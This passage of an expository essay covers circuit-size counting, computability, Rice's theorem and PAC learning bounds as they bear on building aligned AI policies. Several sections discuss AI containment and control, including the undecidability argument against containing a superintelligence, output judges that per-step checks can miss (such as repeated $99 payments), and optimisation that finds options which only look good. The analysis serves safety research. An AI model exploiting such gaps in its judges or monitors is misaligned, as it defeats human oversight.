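Other critics wanted a process that keeps certain properties indefinitely, whereas Roko's circuit receives an input and produces an output only once. Roko replied that the same argument works for processes. This is true over a limited period if each row of the table stands for a history instead of a single input. Over three decisions, the three-state example has 2^129 policies, and one of them is at least as good as all the others. If the process never ends, a table of histories has infinitely many rows,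 and a finite circuit can follow the policy only if it doesn't need to store most of the past.

One critic added that a superintelligence must be able to improve itself, and that this might always carry a risk of disaster. Roko replied that the critic had defined superintelligence as outperforming ten billion humans at everything, which would include refraining from AI research. The critic accepted that a cautious superintelligence was logically possible, but did not think the formal proof had established it.

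Another objection was that real machines give off heat and take time, so they affect the world in ways the table leaves out. Roko replied that the proof concerns a mathematical object, but also claimed that a compact approximation of the best table would easily fit in the world and produce less waste heat than a team of human advisers. Finiteness does not support this second claim, which is about size.

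### Counting small circuits

In *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon studied networks of switches and showed how large such circuits may have to be. The modern version of his argument compares the number of Boolean functions, which take n bits and return one bit, with the number of small circuits.

There are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions, because a table has 2^n rows and each can hold a 0 or a 1. To count circuits, we can use a method from Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, a 1989 critique of the proposal that robots should look up every action in a table prepared in advance. A gate with two inputs has four possible input combinations, so there are 2^4 = 16 types of gate. To describe a circuit of g gates, we state the type of each gate and which of the g + n available signals feed its two inputs, and then choose one signal as the output.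 There are therefore at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

circuits with g gates. Smaller circuits need no separate count, because one can add gates whose output goes nowhere.

There are 2^1,024 functions of ten inputs. With 50 gates, the formula gives about 2^797 circuits, so even if each computed a different function, they would cover fewer than one function in 10^68. Circuits with 62 gates would cover at most one in 27, so more than 96% of the functions need at least 63 gates.

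For larger n, *Separating Circuits* (2021) tightens the count by dividing by g!, since renumbering the gates does not change the circuit. The base-2 logarithm of the number of circuits is then roughly g × log2(g), which must reach 2^n for the circuits to cover all the functions. This happens when g is about 2^n/n, because log2(g) is then only slightly less than n. For any fixed percentage, the share of functions that need at least that percentage fewer gates than 2^n/n shrinks to zero as n grows.

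Ginsberg reaches a similar but less precise conclusion, that the number of gates is on the order of 2^n. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) restates Shannon's bound in terms of description length. A table is a string of 2^n bits, a circuit is a description of that string, and most strings have no description much shorter than themselves.

### Three hundred inputs

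A sentence of about 37 characters takes up roughly 300 bits. A table with 300 input bits has 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, rows. Almost every function of 300 bits needs roughly 2^300/300, or 7 × 10^87, gates, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Even if every atom were a gate, circuits built from them could compute fewer than one in 2^(2 × 10^90) of these functions.

Cleverer design cannot reduce this number much, but circuits don't need many more gates than this. Lupanov proved in 1958 that about 2^n/n gates are enough for every function. His construction arranges the table as a grid and cuts it into strips so narrow that many columns within a strip are identical, which lets the circuit treat them together. With 300 inputs, a grid of 2^25 rows and strips of 250 rows, the formula in *Separating Circuits* gives about 8 × 10^87 gates, compared with about 6 × 10^90 for the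 selector method.

The layout of real hardware can increase the number of gates needed. *The complexity of multilayer d-dimensional circuits* (2021) cites results that flat circuits with no crossing wires need on the order of 2^n gates in the worst case, which loses Lupanov's saving.

Allowing errors does little to reduce the size of the circuit that a typical function needs. As *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) explains, Shannon's argument also covers circuits that only approximate a function. For almost all functions of 300 inputs, a circuit that is right on just 55% of the possible input combinations (a coin toss would be right on 50%) still needs more than 10^85 gates. Ginsberg gives a similar reply to the suggestion that a robot could move 1.5 inches when the ideal is 1.6. Even if the circuit only had to decide whether to act at all, a typical plan would need an exponential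 number of gates.

### Why the policy we want may be small

Even so, a good policy may not need an impossibly large circuit. "Almost all functions" refers to a uniform count, which treats the right answer in each situation as unrelated to the right answer in any other. But the policies people want usually have some pattern.

The parity function, which returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, is a simple example of a pattern. With 300 inputs, its table has 2 × 10^90 rows, like the table of any other function of 300 inputs, and the output is 1 in half of them. Yet 299 gates can compute it, each combining the running result with one more input. A circuit that ignored even one input would be right only half the time.

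Ginsberg's own examples also allow short solutions. He considers a robot that must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake" and notes that it could face more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Nine blocks can be arranged in stacks in exactly 4,596,553 ways. One short rule works for all of them: if any stack of two or more blocks is not a correct beginning of the word, the robot moves that stack's top block to the table; otherwise, it adds the next letter. Ginsberg acknowledges that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson had found a plan for this task, but objects that it relied on sensors designed for the purpose, which reported how much of "fruitcake" was already built and which block had to move first to clear a given one. He considers a complete plan impractical if the sensors report only whether each block is clear.

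He expected harder tasks to be different. In chess, moving one piece by one square can change the best move, and he saw no reason to think that a complete plan would fit into a reasonable number of gates. Programs on ordinary computers now beat the best human players, although chess has more than 10^40 possible positions. They calculate during the game, as Ginsberg recommended, and they don't play perfectly. Perhaps a perfect chess player would need an enormous circuit while an excellent one would need only a small one. Similarly, Roko's best table might be impossible to build even if a slightly worse one fitted on a single chip.

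Ginsberg also considered whether the same argument might seem to show that machines cannot plan, since a computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates. He thought not, because people solve planning problems by "figuring out what to do" and a machine could perhaps imitate them, provided that the environment behaves predictably. Human brains show that a system of feasible size can behave competently. This gives some support to Roko's compact approximation, but less than it seems to, because the proof concerns everything people could in principle do with their hands and voices, including things that nobody would know to do. For example, a group of people could in principle write down the formula for an undiscovered drug, because the required movements are easy, but a machine that imitated the group would lack the formula just as they do.

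Mathematicians also cannot currently prove that a particular useful policy is too big. According to *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021), the best known lower bound for an explicit function was barely above 3n gates, where n is the number of inputs. An explicit function is, roughly, one with a definite description whose answers can be checked efficiently. For 300 inputs, the bound is only slightly more than 900 gates. The main method behind such results cannot reach 5n. Shannon's proof is non-constructive in the same way as Roko's, because it guarantees that hard functions are abundant without identifying one.

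The size of a working system's circuit can be evidence of how it works. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* considers a black box that either calculates a function or looks up stored answers. If the box is too small to hold the table but answers correctly across the whole range of inputs, it must be exploiting some pattern. We can therefore infer from a capable AI system's ordinary size that its own behaviour is compressible, but not that better behaviour would be.

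### From existence to a method

A good policy can exist as a function but be too large to build, or be small enough to build when nobody has a method for finding it. Shannon's paper distinguished working out what a given circuit does, which he called comparatively simple, from the generally harder problem of finding a circuit that meets given requirements. *Investigating the Power of Circuits with MOD6 Gates* (2018) raises a related issue. Computer scientists usually call a circuit feasible if its size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, but they also ask how the circuits are constructed. A small circuit may exist for every input length even though no single procedure produces them all.

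Checking every table is hopeless even for small systems. With nine input bits and one output bit, there are 2^512, or about 10^154, tables. Good methods use the problem's structure to avoid this search. For example, a programmer who has the transition probabilities and rewards of a Markov decision process can solve it without listing its policies. For a superintelligence, the information needed would include a model of the world and a statement of what people want, and specifying what people want also takes bits. A separate question is whether anyone could recognise a good policy by examining its program.

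One participant in the discussion sketched a constructive alternative to Roko's proof. The system would model people and the world, predict how desirable a representative sample of people would find each possible state of the world after learning more about it, and then search for the best state and a reliable way to reach it. Another participant replied that such a search is dangerous. Choosing the best of 20 local childminders is probably fine, but searching every possible arrangement of matter in a two-metre cube could find one that scores well and is terrible in ways the searcher doesn't understand.

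The sketch already accounted for this by marking down options whose value is uncertain, with a larger penalty for a wider search. Picking one of 20 childminders takes just over 4 bits of selection, while picking one arrangement of matter would take vastly more, so the penalty would have to be much stronger. The critic remained doubtful and preferred to start with human candidates and screen them with interviews and drug tests. Both search spaces contain good childminders, but searching the narrower one is much less likely to end with something that only appears to be a good childminder.

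## Countably many programs: what computability rules out

Programs are countable, but by Cantor's diagonal argument the policies of an agent that runs forever are not. Most of these policies are therefore uncomputable, meaning no program produces them. The encyclopedia article *Computability Theory* draws the same contrast between finite instructions and sets of natural numbers.

Most policies are also uncomputable in the sense of measure. Suppose we choose a1 or a2 by a separate fair coin toss for each history in the three-state example. Any particular policy has probability zero, because infinitely many tosses would have to match it. There are only countably many computable policies, so their total probability is also zero, and the tosses produce an uncomputable policy with probability 1.

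Ruling out uncomputable policies doesn't help predict what a laboratory will build, because everything it builds is a program. The set of computable policies that always take a1 at s0 and the set that sometimes take a2 there are both countably infinite, so they have the same cardinality. Ruling out uncomputable policies also doesn't restrict behaviour over a limited period, because for any uncomputable policy, some program with a long enough lookup table agrees with it on the first billion histories.

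Computability puts a more useful limit on what one program can determine about others. Suppose we list all programs and, on each history hk, run the kth program and take the other action. This procedure sometimes fails to return an action, because some programs on the list never return one and no program can reliably identify them. If the procedure always returned an action, it would be a program for a policy that no program computes, which is a contradiction.

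Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text. If p would run forever, D stops, and if p would stop, D runs forever. Given its own text, D would stop exactly if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

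### What Rice's theorem forbids

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) extended this result to every non-trivial behavioural property of programs. A property is behavioural if it depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem is that no program can decide such a property correctly for every program. A program's length is not a behavioural property, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

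For example, suppose a checker could always decide whether a program chooses a1 after every history. To find out whether some program p halts on input i, we write a program t that, given any history, runs p on i, ignores the result and then chooses a1. If p halts on i, t chooses a1 after every history, but if p runs forever, t never chooses anything. We could therefore use the checker on t to solve the halting problem.

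For any other property, t runs p on i and then behaves like some program that has the property. This works if a program that never answers lacks the property. If it has the property, we apply the argument to the opposite property, since a checker for one also checks the other.

The theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but for any given program some checker gives the right answer. Either a checker that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" will be right, although we may not know which. Rice remarked that special methods will exist for particular functions. A checker can also be right whenever it gives a verdict, as long as it sometimes answers "don't know".

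The theorem also doesn't measure how common the failures are. If each program is weighted by its description length so that the weights have a finite sum, then finitely many programs account for 99.9% of the total. Some finite table lists the right answer for every one of them, but the proof that it exists doesn't show how to construct it, and no general method can fill in such tables. Large AI systems would probably fall in the remaining 0.1% because their descriptions are so long.

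### Can a program contain a superintelligence?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. It models a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives the state of the world, D, and acts on the world according to its output. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that decides whether running R on D will harm humans.

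Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and an input I, runs T on I, and then calls a routine that harms humans. T is isolated from the world and can't harm anyone by itself, so HaltHarm does harm if and only if T halts on I. A perfect Harm procedure would therefore solve the halting problem.

To move from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate every Turing machine and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. They treat an isolated Turing machine as harmless, so in their view the ability to simulate anything is not dangerous by itself. For a general-purpose computer that cannot act on the world, Harm could return "false" every time. The problem becomes undecidable if the machine will carry out whatever harmful program its input describes,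 and designers can try to build a machine that won't do this.

The definition of containment is also strict, because the strategy must never block a harmless action. Suppose a strategy simulates R for a million steps and allows it to act only if the simulation finishes without harm. This strategy never lets HaltHarm do damage, because the simulation either reveals the harm, if T halts early enough, or reaches the step limit. Its only mistakes are blocking harmless programs, including every HaltHarm program whose T never halts. Its main weakness is that the simulation must predict how the program will affect people. This is easy for HaltHarm, which contains an explicitly harmful instruction.

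Alfonseca and colleagues consider whether restricting the class of programs would help. They argue that formal verification, which proves that a program meets a specification, works only for highly restricted classes, such as programs for train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation, and would take the state of the world as input. But a program that always prints 0 is easy to verify, even if it is written in such a language and takes such an input. Their argument is stronger as an observation about current methods, since nobody knows how to write a verifiable program that can deal with epidemics or poverty, two problems they hope superintelligence would help to solve.

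Alfonseca and colleagues also compare containment with a puzzle about small Turing machines. Among machines with a given number of states, a "busy beaver" is one that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before halting. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016, researchers still could not analyze about 40 five-state machines, and Alfonseca and colleagues thought that a superintelligence would be even harder to inspect. In 2024, however, participants in an online project called the Busy Beaver Challenge showed that the five-state champion is a machine found in 1989, which halts after 47,176,870 steps. There are about 6 × 10^13 five-state machines, and the participants used different methods for different kinds. Larger cases may remain too hard to solve. One six-state machine, found in 2010, runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before it halts.

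*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But undecidability concerns questions about unlimited time or infinitely many cases, so anyone with a copy of a program can still find out what it does in its first thousand steps on a given input by running it in isolation.

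Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use smartphones every day without any proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may be right, but the reason would have to be a difference between superintelligences and phone apps, and Rice's theorem applies to both.

### Building from verified parts

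Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no procedure can verify every AI system, and propose building systems that are aligned by design. A developer starts with a finite set of models known to be aligned and a finite set of operations that preserve alignment. Every system the developer can build from these in finitely many steps is therefore aligned. If the operations keep producing new systems, the set of these systems is infinite, and it is countable because each system has a finite recipe.

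This argument is valid, but its conclusion depends largely on its two assumptions. Melo and colleagues call the base models and operations "axioms" and do not verify any that would be adequate for a general AI system. In their model, a system is aligned if a judge, a computable function that examines an input and an output, approves the system's output for every input. Whether composition preserves alignment depends on the judge. Suppose the judge approves any number within 1 of the input. A program that adds 1 passes, but running it twice adds 2, which fails. If the judge instead approves any output between 0 and 1, feeding one passing program's output into another also passes, because the second program's output is between 0 and 1 for every input.

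Melo and colleagues show that a system built from parts that always halt can itself be guaranteed to halt. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation, so a finite stack of layers always halts.

Melo and colleagues' most concrete construction is a filter. If the judge rejects a model's output, the system returns a fallback that the judge approves. This works for any model that always halts, as long as the judge also halts and approves at least one output for every input. The filter alone gives infinitely many verified systems, one for each model it could be applied to. The proof doesn't depend on what the model outputs, so the quality of the guarantee depends on the judge. In one example, an image classifier must report its confidence that a picture shows a cat as a number between 0 and 1. The judge can check this with two comparisons, whereas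 a judge that checks whether emails are harmless would have to predict what their readers will do. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

They also warn that the guarantee may fail when a program runs a language model in a loop, as AI agents do. The loop may never end, and the judge assesses only one output at a time. For example, a judge that approves any payment below $100 would allow a thousand payments of $99. To prevent this, the judge would have to see the whole history.

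To prevent endless loops, Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They also propose subtracting from the system's reward a penalty that grows with time, so that stopping eventually becomes the better choice. The counter works whatever the model computes, but the penalty works only if the system really maximises that reward, and whether a trained system pursues its specified objective is the question they set out to address. Stopping also doesn't guarantee safety. HaltHarm, for example, does its damage just before it halts and is harmless only when it runs forever.

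### Programs that always halt

Melo and colleagues conclude that alignment becomes decidable once a system is guaranteed to halt. This is true if every input is L bits long, because one can run the system on all 2^L inputs and ask the judge about each output, but it is not true in general if inputs can have any length. Rice had already shown that properties of the set of all outputs remain undecidable for programs that always halt.

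*Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2016) discusses the problem of deciding whether a primitive recursive function ever outputs 0. Primitive recursive functions are, roughly, those computed by programs that fix the number of repetitions of each loop before it starts, so they always halt. Even so, no program can solve this problem for every such function. To see why, take any program p and input i, and let f(n) run p on i for n steps, then return 0 if p has halted and 1 if not. The function f always returns an answer, and it outputs 0 for some n exactly if p halts on i, so a program that solved the problem would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If 0 stands for a forbidden action, no general procedure can tell which of these programs ever take it.

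Matos also studies what happens when fixed functions process the input and output of f. If the input function can pass only finitely many values to f, we can test them all. If the output function never returns 0, the answer is "no" for every f. This second case resembles the filter, which makes alignment decidable by making it true of every model.

Rice's theorem does not hold in full for programs that always halt. For example, we can decide whether such a program chooses a1 after one particular history by running it. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) describes exactly which properties are decidable for classes of this kind. Some concern the complexity of a program's outputs. Suppose we number the programs in the class and define the complexity of a list of outputs as the lowest number of any program that produces it. The outputs of program 15 then never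 have a complexity above 15. To decide whether the complexity of its first n outputs is at most n + 10 for every n, we need to check only n = 0 to 4, because the limit is at least 15 from then on. Testing outputs alone could not always settle this, so a program's code can give information that no finite number of tests provides, though outputs of low complexity can still be harmful.

### Finite machines

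Real computers have finite memory, which makes such questions decidable in principle. A machine with M bits of memory, including its record of where it is in the program, has 2^M possible states. If it receives no new input and has not halted after 2^M steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. That limit is about a million steps for 20 bits of memory and about 10^301 for 1,000 bits.

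The time needed to check every input grows in the same way. At a million inputs a second, checking all 30-bit inputs takes 18 minutes, and checking all 60-bit inputs takes about 37,000 years. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems so that verification involves roughly 2^80 cases rather than 2^1,000,000. Even 2^80 cases would take a million machines 38 years if each checked a billion cases a second.

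A proof can be much shorter than an exhaustive check. For example, if a program's last step replaces any number below 0 with 0 and any number above 1 with 1, the output is always between 0 and 1, whatever the rest of the program does. Melo and colleagues mention another method, which divides a neural network's inputs into regions where the network is linear and checks each region instead of each input. This can save a lot of work, but a network with n units that are each either on or off can have up to 2^n regions. The method also needs a judge simple enough to assess a whole region at once.

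Time limits remove the self-reference behind the impossibility proofs. Melo and colleagues explain undecidability with a model that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. A model that must answer within a million steps can't finish running a verifier that takes a billion. Melo and colleagues object that checking one computer then requires a larger one, which itself needs checking, and so on. A developer verifying a single system can stop after the first check, provided there is another reason to trust the verifier.

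Designers can also accept only programs that come with a proof. Programmers accept a similar restriction when they use a compiler that rejects code whose data types it can't verify, including some code that would have run correctly. Any such restriction excludes some computable policies. If every program in a language halts, flipping the kth program's choice at history hk gives a computable policy that the language cannot express. The designer of a neural network chooses the architecture, but training chooses the weights, so a proof must either cover every possible setting of the weights, as the filter's does, or apply to the specific network that training produced.

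### An optimal policy that no program computes

Planning is routine in a finite, fully known Markov decision process, but it can become undecidable if the agent sees only part of the state. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines an even harder case, in which the agent doesn't know what kind of environment it is in. AIXI is an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. It gives positive weight to every environment in a large class that includes all computable ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under the weighted mixture.

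Leike and Hutter prove that no program computes AIXI's policy. If one did, we could write another program for an adversarial environment, which gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows AIXI's policy and 1 at every step after it first deviates. This environment is computable, so AIXI assigns it some positive weight, say one in a million. While AIXI follows its policy and receives no reward, it learns to predict this, so the average future reward it expects falls towards 0 and eventually below one in a million. But deviating has an expected value of at least one in a million, because the adversarial environment fits everything AIXI has seen and would give a reward of 1 at every step from then on. AIXI should therefore deviate, which contradicts its policy being optimal.

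Leike and Hutter also ask whether a program could approximate AIXI through a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Functions with this property are called limit computable, and Leike and Hutter consider it a minimum requirement for an ideal meant to guide practical research. The usual definition of AIXI with an infinite horizon is not limit computable, for two reasons.

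One reason is that when two actions have the same value, an agent can't establish that they are equal by estimating their values ever more precisely. It can avoid this problem by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. The other reason is that the usual definition of value counts only rewards in histories that continue forever, although some environments in the mixture may end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and lets the environment continue without further reward. The usual definition favours the second action. Leike and Hutter count all rewards instead, and show that a nearly optimal version of AIXI is then limit computable.

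If the agent knows the true environment, and that environment is computable and never ends, an ordinary program can compute a nearly optimal policy. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from considering every environment at once.

If AIXI acts for exactly m steps, its optimal policy is computable, because there are only finitely many distinct policies over those steps and a program can store the best one in a finite table. But no single program can produce the right table for every m.

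## How many examples it takes to narrow down a policy

A policy can be computable and still be hard to find. Learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, gives bounds on how many examples a learner needs to find a good policy. These bounds depend on the hypothesis class, the set of functions (here, policies) the learner picks from.

### The bound for a finite class

Suppose each example is a state and the right action in that state. The states come independently from one fixed distribution, and at least one policy in the class H is right in every state. After m examples, the learner picks any policy that agrees with all of them. A policy's error is the probability that it takes a wrong action in a new state from the same distribution.

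Call a policy bad if its error is above ε. A bad policy agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). By a rule called the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. H contains at most |H| bad policies, so the probability that any of them agrees with every example is below |H| × e^(−εm). This is at most δ if

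m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Here ε is the error rate we will accept, and δ is the chance that some bad policy happens to fit the sample. A learner with this guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Leslie Valiant introduced this model of learning in 1984.

The bound also applies when a developer leaves a language model unchanged and only searches for a good prompt. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that the possible prompts form a finite but enormous class. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens. The table compares this class with three others for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

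| Hypothesis class | Natural logarithm of its size | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Policies with a 20-bit description | 13.9 | 370 |
| All policies for 100 states and 4 actions | 138.6 | 2,865 |
| Prompts of 20 tokens | 216.4 | 4,420 |
| Settings of a billion 16-bit weights | 1.1 × 10^10 | 2.2 × 10^11 |

The number of examples needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of the class size. One more bit of description doubles the class but adds only about 14 examples. Reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million adds 184 examples, while halving ε doubles the total.

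The 2,865 examples for the full set of policies are far more than the 100 states. If all states are equally common, about 400 examples give a 99% chance of seeing at least 95 of them, and the learner can simply memorise the actions. The bound is higher because it holds for every distribution of states and because the union bound adds up overlapping failures as if they were separate. Memorising is the only option because this class contains every combination of actions, so the right action in one state gives no information about any other. For a 20-bit class, 370 examples are enough even if there are a million states, so the learner gives most of its correct answers in states it has never seen.

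The last row counts weight settings, many of which compute the same function. Explaining why trained networks generalise despite such huge classes requires a different kind of count.

### Infinite classes

The formula gives no finite answer for an infinite class, but some infinite classes are easy to learn. Suppose a robot should brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some distance t, which can be any positive number. The learner brakes at every distance up to the largest at which an example showed braking, so it makes mistakes only between that distance and t. If distances vary continuously, its error is above 5% only if no example fell in the 5% of situations just below t. With m examples, the chance of that is 0.95^m, which is below 1% when m is at least 90.

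The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension explains why so few examples are enough. A class of two-action policies "shatters" a set of situations if it contains a policy for every possible assignment of actions to them. The class's VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. The braking rules shatter any single distance but no pair, because a rule that brakes at five metres, for example, also brakes at three, so their VC dimension is 1.

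An infinite class of policies may produce only a few different patterns of actions on m situations. The braking rules produce at most m + 1 patterns, compared with 2^m for unrestricted policies. If a class has VC dimension d, the number of patterns grows no faster than roughly m^d, which the factor e^(−εm) eventually outweighs. A more careful version of the union bound can therefore count patterns instead of policies. According to *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025), the number of examples needed then grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as d/ε if some policy in the class is perfect and as d/ε² if none has to be. Finite classes also need more examples without a perfect policy: the 20-bit class then needs about 3,700 to keep training error from understating true error by more than 0.05.

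*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that if the VC dimension is infinite, no finite number of examples suffices for every distribution and every target. If the dimension is finite, any learner that fits all the examples succeeds, provided the class meets a technical condition that ensures the relevant probabilities exist. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) shows that this condition cannot simply be dropped, by presenting a class of dimension 1 with a learner that fits every example but is not PAC.

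Cardinality is a poor guide to the VC dimension. The braking rules are uncountable but have dimension 1, whereas the computable policies are countable but have infinite dimension, because a lookup table can assign any actions to any finite set of histories.

Description length offers a way to learn from the larger class. Instead of giving every policy the same share of the permitted failure probability δ, we give a policy with an L-bit description a share of δ × 2^(−L). The union bound still works, because the shares add up to at most δ, and a policy that fits all the examples has an error of at most ε if

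m ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The required number now depends on which policy the learner finds. A 20-bit policy again needs 370 examples, and a 1,000-bit policy needs about 14,000. No single number is enough for every policy in the class, so this doesn't contradict the result about infinite VC dimension.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem applies when the class of policies is unrestricted. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions in 2,000 equally common situations, and the learner has 1,000 examples, which leaves at least 1,000 situations unseen. If every policy is equally likely to be the right one, the learner's choice in each unseen situation has a 50% chance of being wrong, whatever method it uses. Its average error across all policies is at least 25%, so its expected error must be at least that high for at least one target policy. With infinitely many situations, the same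 argument works for any number of examples.

Arvan's conclusion about misaligned functions relies on the same equal weights. The theorem shows that a learner must favour some policies over others to do well, and that its success depends on whether those policies suit the task. It doesn't show that learning fails in practice.

### When the axioms of mathematics leave the answer open

The VC dimension determines whether a class of two-action policies is PAC learnable, but some other learning problems have no such test. In *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017) describe one for which the existence of a learner can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC). A journal version, "Learnability can be undecidable", appeared in 2019.

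In their problem, an unknown distribution puts all its weight on some countable set of numbers between 0 and 1. The learner sees m random draws and must name a finite set of numbers that contains nearly all the weight.

This would be easy with whole numbers, because the learner could name every number up to the largest draw. A new draw is larger than all m earlier ones with probability at most 1/(m + 1), so after 99 draws the named numbers leave out at most 1% of the weight on average. This method fails for numbers between 0 and 1, because infinitely many of them lie below the largest draw.

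The continuum hypothesis says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the continuum. If it is true, the numbers from 0 to 1 have another ordering, unrelated to their size, in which only countably many come before any given number. We can then fix, for each number x, a numbered list of the numbers before it. Any x and a number y on its list define a finite set, which contains x and everything on the list up to and including y. The learner names every number in the sets defined by pairs of its draws. Among its m draws and one new draw, some pair defines a set that contains all m + 1, so the new draw is left out only if it belongs to that pair. The probability that it is left out is at most 2/(m + 1), so 199 draws are enough for an average loss of 1%.

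If there are other cardinalities between that of the whole numbers and the continuum, the learner has to combine more draws to define each finite set. The cardinality of the whole numbers is written ℵ0, the next larger one ℵ1, and so on. Ben-David and colleagues prove that sets defined by k draws are enough exactly when the domain has a cardinality below ℵk. The problem is therefore learnable if and only if the continuum is smaller than ℵω, the first cardinality above all of these. Work by Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen implies that ZFC can neither prove nor refute that the continuum is this small, assuming that ZFC is consistent. It also follows that no quantity whose lower bounds can always be verified with finitely many points and functions, as the VC dimension's can, determines learnability for problems of this general kind.

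The result concerns an idealised learner, which can be any function from samples to answers, even one that no program computes. The continuum hypothesis guarantees that a suitable ordering exists but gives no procedure for using it. *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2019) argues that no algorithm solves the problem, so it is not learnable in the sense that matters for computers. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, reserves "undecidable" for questions that no Turing machine can answer and calls this result "independent" instead. A real computer also stores numbers as finite strings, which are countable, so the method for whole numbers works there. Ben-David and colleagues say that their example may not arise in practical applications, and they present it as a weakness in the definition of learning.

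Set theory can also affect more familiar tasks. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, study learning from positive examples alone, as when medical records list confirmed cases of a disease but never certify anyone as healthy. In their main example, each important hypothesis is the same huge set A plus one extra point. A learner that sees only members of A has to guess which extra point to include. If it can choose at random, it picks from a long list, and its guess rarely adds much error. A deterministic learner must vary its guess with the sample. For one such class, of VC dimension two, whether any rule for doing so works can't be decided in ZFC. On countable domains the question has an ordinary combinatorial answer.

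### Learners that are programs

In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a version of PAC learning in which the learner has to be a program. *Find a witness or shatter* (2023) describes and develops this version. Under this requirement, a finite VC dimension is not always enough to make a class of functions learnable.

Suppose situations come in pairs, one pair for each program. The policy for program p acts in the first situation of p's pair, also acts in the second if p halts, and otherwise waits. This class of policies has VC dimension 1, but no program that must choose a policy from the class can learn it. If such a learner is shown only that acting is right in the first situation of p's pair, it must choose the policy for p, since no other policy in the class acts there. Running that policy in the second situation would then reveal whether p halts, which no program can determine for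 every p. A program that may choose any policy can learn the class by choosing one that acts only where it has seen that acting is right.

*On computable learning of continuous features* (Ackerman, Asilis and colleagues, 2021) describes a class with a similar gap. The class is PAC learnable, but no program that chooses from the class can learn it with a computable number of examples. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) shows, in the spirit of Rice's theorem, that no general procedure can decide whether a class is learnable, even within suitable computable families of classes.

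Later work partly restored a test based on dimension. In *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning*, Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2025) prove that, for any finite number of actions, a computable version of the corresponding dimension determines which classes a program can learn. With two actions, the condition is roughly that a program can take any large enough set of situations and find a pattern of actions that no policy in the class produces. Programs can therefore sometimes overcome the obstacle, unlike the gap in the axioms. It depends on how the class is described, not on the size of the continuum.

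### Compression bounds for language models

A large neural network seems to need a hopeless number of examples if we count all its possible weights. Researchers get better figures by compressing the trained network and using the length of the compressed file as L. Because such a network still makes some mistakes in training, they use a bound of the form

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

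A bound is vacuous if it is no better than the error of random guessing. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including models with over 800 million weights. Each whole document counted as one example in these bounds, which required such severe compression that the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead. Their largest dataset contained 1.2 trillion. They used versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models stored at about two bits per weight, which still write good text. They proved that the first guess at the next token is wrong at most 47.5% of the time for the model with 7 billion weights, and at most 58.3% for the model with 70 billion. Random guessing would be wrong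 99.99% of the time. The larger model fitted the data better, but its guarantee was worse because its description is longer. At two bits per weight, the square-root term is about 6 percentage points for the smaller model and 20 for the larger.

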